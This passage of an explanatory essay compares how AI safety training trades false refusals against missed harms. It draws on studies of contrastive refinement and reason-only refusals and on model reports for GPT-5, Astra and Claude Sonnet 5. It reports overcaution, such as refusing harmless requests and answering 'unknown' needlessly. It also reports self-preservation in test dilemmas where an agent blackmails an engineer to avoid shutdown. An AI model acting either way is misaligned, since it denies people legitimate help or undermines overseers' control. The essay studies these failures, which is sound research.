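with both scores between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.1 earns 0.09, while a safe overview with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6. A bare refusal earns little because it helps nobody. OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing, from refusing anything that resembled advice to asking whether a response would make harm materially easier. The model may describe car thieves' common methods in general terms, for example, but should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm.

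In a controlled comparison, two versions of a model differed only in their safety training. On prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 87 per cent of the older version's responses as safe, compared with 90 per cent of the newer version's. They found the newer version more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the older one in 30 per cent. Among OpenAI's released models, the share of safe responses rose similarly, from 85 per cent for o3 to 90 per cent for GPT-5, although those models differed in many other ways. GPT-5's unsafe responses were also less serious on biology prompts, where 14.7 per cent of them could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

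These results are stronger evidence that the models missed fewer harms than that they made fewer false refusals, because Yuan and colleagues measured helpfulness rather than how often the models refused harmless requests. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness scores from an automated grader rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for harmless and ambiguous ones. Much of the gain therefore came from replacing bare refusals of malicious prompts with refusals that offered something useful.

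### Training a model to tell requests apart

Researchers in two 2026 studies tried to increase the distance between harmful and harmless prompts. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that as models learned to refuse harmful prompts, they also became more likely to refuse harmless ones that looked similar. Training on one prompt changes a model's response to another roughly in proportion to how similarly the model processes the two internally. Ordinary safety training left that similarity almost unchanged, so refusals spread from questions about killing people to questions about killing a computer process.

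The proposed remedy, *contrastive refinement*, adds a stage before safety training. This stage uses 250 harmless prompts that look harmful and 500 harmful ones to train a middle layer of the model to represent the two groups differently. The safety training that follows is unchanged.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) changed the safety training. They split typical refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons that followed. They trained one version of each model on the full refusals and another on the reasons alone.

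| Method and model | False refusals, before and after | Missed harms, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive refinement, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% → 17% | 28% → 19% |
| Contrastive refinement, Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 29% | 5% → 6% |
| Contrastive refinement, Llama-3-8B | 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |
| Reasons only, Llama-3.1-8B | 61% → 29% | 2% → 6% |
| Reasons only, Mistral-7B | 51% → 25% | 0% → 6% |

The false-refusal figures come from OR-Bench for contrastive refinement and from XSTest for Kim and Kim's method. For missed harms, Lu and colleagues averaged results from five tests, while the figures for Kim and Kim come from the less favourable of their two main tests. On the other test, Llama's rate of missed harms stayed at 2 per cent and Mistral's rose from 1 to 4 per cent.

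Only the smallest model improved on both errors, but the other results still look much better than a more permissive threshold alone would produce. Under the normal model, if the larger Qwen model had reduced its false refusals to 29 per cent only by moving its threshold, it would have missed about 25 per cent of harmful prompts. It actually missed 6 per cent. Kim and Kim's Llama model also missed 6 per cent, compared with a predicted 11 per cent.

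Contrastive refinement worsened the larger Qwen model's ordinary answers, which a language model preferred to those of the version trained without this stage only 45.8 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, a method that Jordan found can misstate refusal rates considerably.

Kim and Kim's further experiments help explain why stock refusals reduce compliance with harmless requests. They added the refusal statement only to training responses for prompts containing a particular word. When the word was "money", the model's compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60 to 36 per cent, but its compliance with most questions about the other words changed little. Even beginning every safety response with "Thank you for asking!" resulted in only 44 per cent compliance on XSTest, compared with 71 per cent for reasons alone. A fixed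 opening seems to help a model associate words in the prompt with a type of response, which supports the view that learned associations cause some false refusals, at least in models of this size. Naming the requested action in each reason raised compliance from 71 to 80 per cent.

### Astra and Sonnet 5

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was more helpful with legitimate ones. It was less likely to refuse harmless requests or to add excessive or judgemental caveats. Changing the refusal threshold alone could not have reduced both errors, so Astra probably either distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better or gives better partial answers.

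OpenAI built its production tests around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, which may have exaggerated the improvement. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 20 per cent of cases, independently. If the test includes only cases that the older model failed, the newer one will look far better because it will fail on just 20 per cent of them. Related models tend to make the same mistakes, so this apparent advantage would be smaller in practice. OpenAI also tested the models without the classifiers that customers encounter, so the comparison measures the models' own judgement, not the false refusals of the whole system.

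Astra can also adopt a stricter refusal boundary for users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk, which then covers more requests that could serve good or bad ends. This moves the threshold for those users, but it can reduce both errors overall if the flag is informative. Suppose the flag catches half of all malicious users and 2 per cent of honest ones, and tells OpenAI something that the request itself does not. With the lawyer example's figures and a distance of 2, the best thresholds give:

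| Policy | Honest users refused | Malicious requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 9.0% | 25.5% |
| Separate thresholds: flagged users | 60.6% | 1.2% |
| Separate thresholds: other users | 4.7% | 37.4% |
| Separate thresholds: everyone combined | 5.8% | 19.3% |

The total number of errors falls because the developer knows more about each user. But honest people flagged by mistake are seriously harmed, so the system would need a way for them to challenge the flag.

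Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a less encouraging case. Anthropic tested its models as coding agents on 61 malicious cybersecurity requests and 61 permitted but sensitive ones, running each request ten times. The distance in the table is an estimate that assumes the normal model. For example, Sonnet 4.6 refused 76.6 per cent of malicious requests, which puts the mean for those requests 0.73 standard deviations above the threshold. It completed 97.3 per cent of permitted requests, which puts their mean 1.93 standard deviations below the threshold.

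| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 97.3% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 2.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.2% | 89.2% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 3.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% | 4.0 |

Sonnet 5 differs from its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, mostly in having a stricter threshold. If Sonnet 4.6 had been strict enough to refuse as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5, it would have completed about 89 per cent of the permitted ones, slightly less than Sonnet 5 did. The small difference in distance could be due to chance because there were so few distinct requests. If 1 per cent of such requests are malicious, the change is worthwhile only if answering a malicious request does more than about 36 times as much harm as failing to complete a permitted one. Mythos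 5 refused more malicious requests and completed more permitted ones than Sonnet 4.6, so the trade-off is not inherent in the task.

In Anthropic's broader tests without additional instructions, Sonnet 5 gave unsafe responses to harmful requests and refused harmless ones slightly more often than Sonnet 4.6. Adding the Claude app's instructions to Sonnet 5 raised its rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 96.7 to 99.2 per cent, but also raised its over-refusal rate from 0.59 to 1.54 per cent, as one would expect from a stricter threshold.

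Excessive caution also affected answers to questions that did not ask for help with anything dangerous. A test of social bias includes questions that lack the information needed to answer them, so the right answer is "unknown". Sonnet 5 got 98.6 per cent of these right, up from 97.5 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. But on questions that did contain the answer, its accuracy was 72.4 per cent, down from 88.1 per cent, almost entirely because it answered "unknown".

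Anthropic's reviewers saw behaviour that could reduce both excessive caution and overreach. In cybersecurity conversations, Sonnet 5 tended to ask what the user wanted a tool for before starting work, while Sonnet 4.6 more often helped step by step until a request became clearly harmful. In a surveillance test, Sonnet 5 drew up the requested categories for profiling people but declined to apply them to real social media posts.

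### Written guidance for doubtful cases

Companies also write guidance on how their models should act when unsure. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mainly explains the reasons for good behaviour and keeps a few fixed rules for the highest stakes. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would work best for all of them. Under this informal version of the threshold formula, some requests are too dangerous to help with even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are acceptable even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer could do little harm.

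The fixed rules do not depend on such estimates. They protect against a user who argues the model into a wrong estimate, but they also apply in the rare case where following them would do more harm than breaking them. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 was the first of its models to criticise the requirement to follow these rules even when it considers them unethical.

Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, models should consider how serious the consequences of a wrong assumption would be before deciding whether to ask a question. OpenAI describes Astra as filling in routine gaps itself and asking when the answer could change the outcome. While it waits, it can continue with work that does not depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. A storage agent following this pattern could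 ask about the old files and clear temporary ones while it waited. It would still have to judge whether archiving the old files was consequential enough to require an answer first.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that ranks human control above completing a task. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This would correct an agent that values finishing too highly, because no reward for finishing could outweigh a known rule. But the agent still has to recognise what counts as a rule, and an agent that treats every access error as a prohibition will stop too often. More specific guidance, such as a list of the systems the agent may change, would help it tell which limits are real.

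### Learning from reasons or from cases

No document can cover every situation, so a document's value depends on whether training carries over to situations it doesn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could achieve its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and averaged its rate of misbehaviour over three such tests.

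| Additional training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind, 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

To produce the responses with better reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues told the model to acknowledge its uncertainty about what it should do, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training on the responses. The difference between 15 and 3 per cent is good evidence that seeing the reasons helped, since the model behaved well in both sets of examples.

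This is weaker evidence about new situations, because the training dilemmas resembled the tests. The advice data is more informative, because in those conversations the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, yet the training affected what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated audit, where training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour.

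That result does not isolate the effect of reasons, however, because the larger set of similar dilemmas also included reasoning. The audit mainly shows the value of training on something unlike the test. A more direct comparison involves the last step of preparing the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, misbehaviour on the tests was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent, although the users' questions were the same. The quality of the responses clearly mattered, but rewriting could have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it.

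Training on documents clearly unlike test cases also helped. In another experiment, a mixture of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefits of such training persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and do not fully understand why the methods work.

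All these tests measure harmful action, so a model could do well on them by becoming reluctant to act in any difficult situation. The results therefore do not establish that the training avoids excessive caution. To find out, researchers would need to include matching situations in which a bold step is authorised and right.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, give a reason to expect that examples alone leave a model's objective unsettled. They trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of desired behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on the specification in the documents. The alignment examples fitted both sets of values, just as the lava-avoiding robot's training maps fitted any score for lava.
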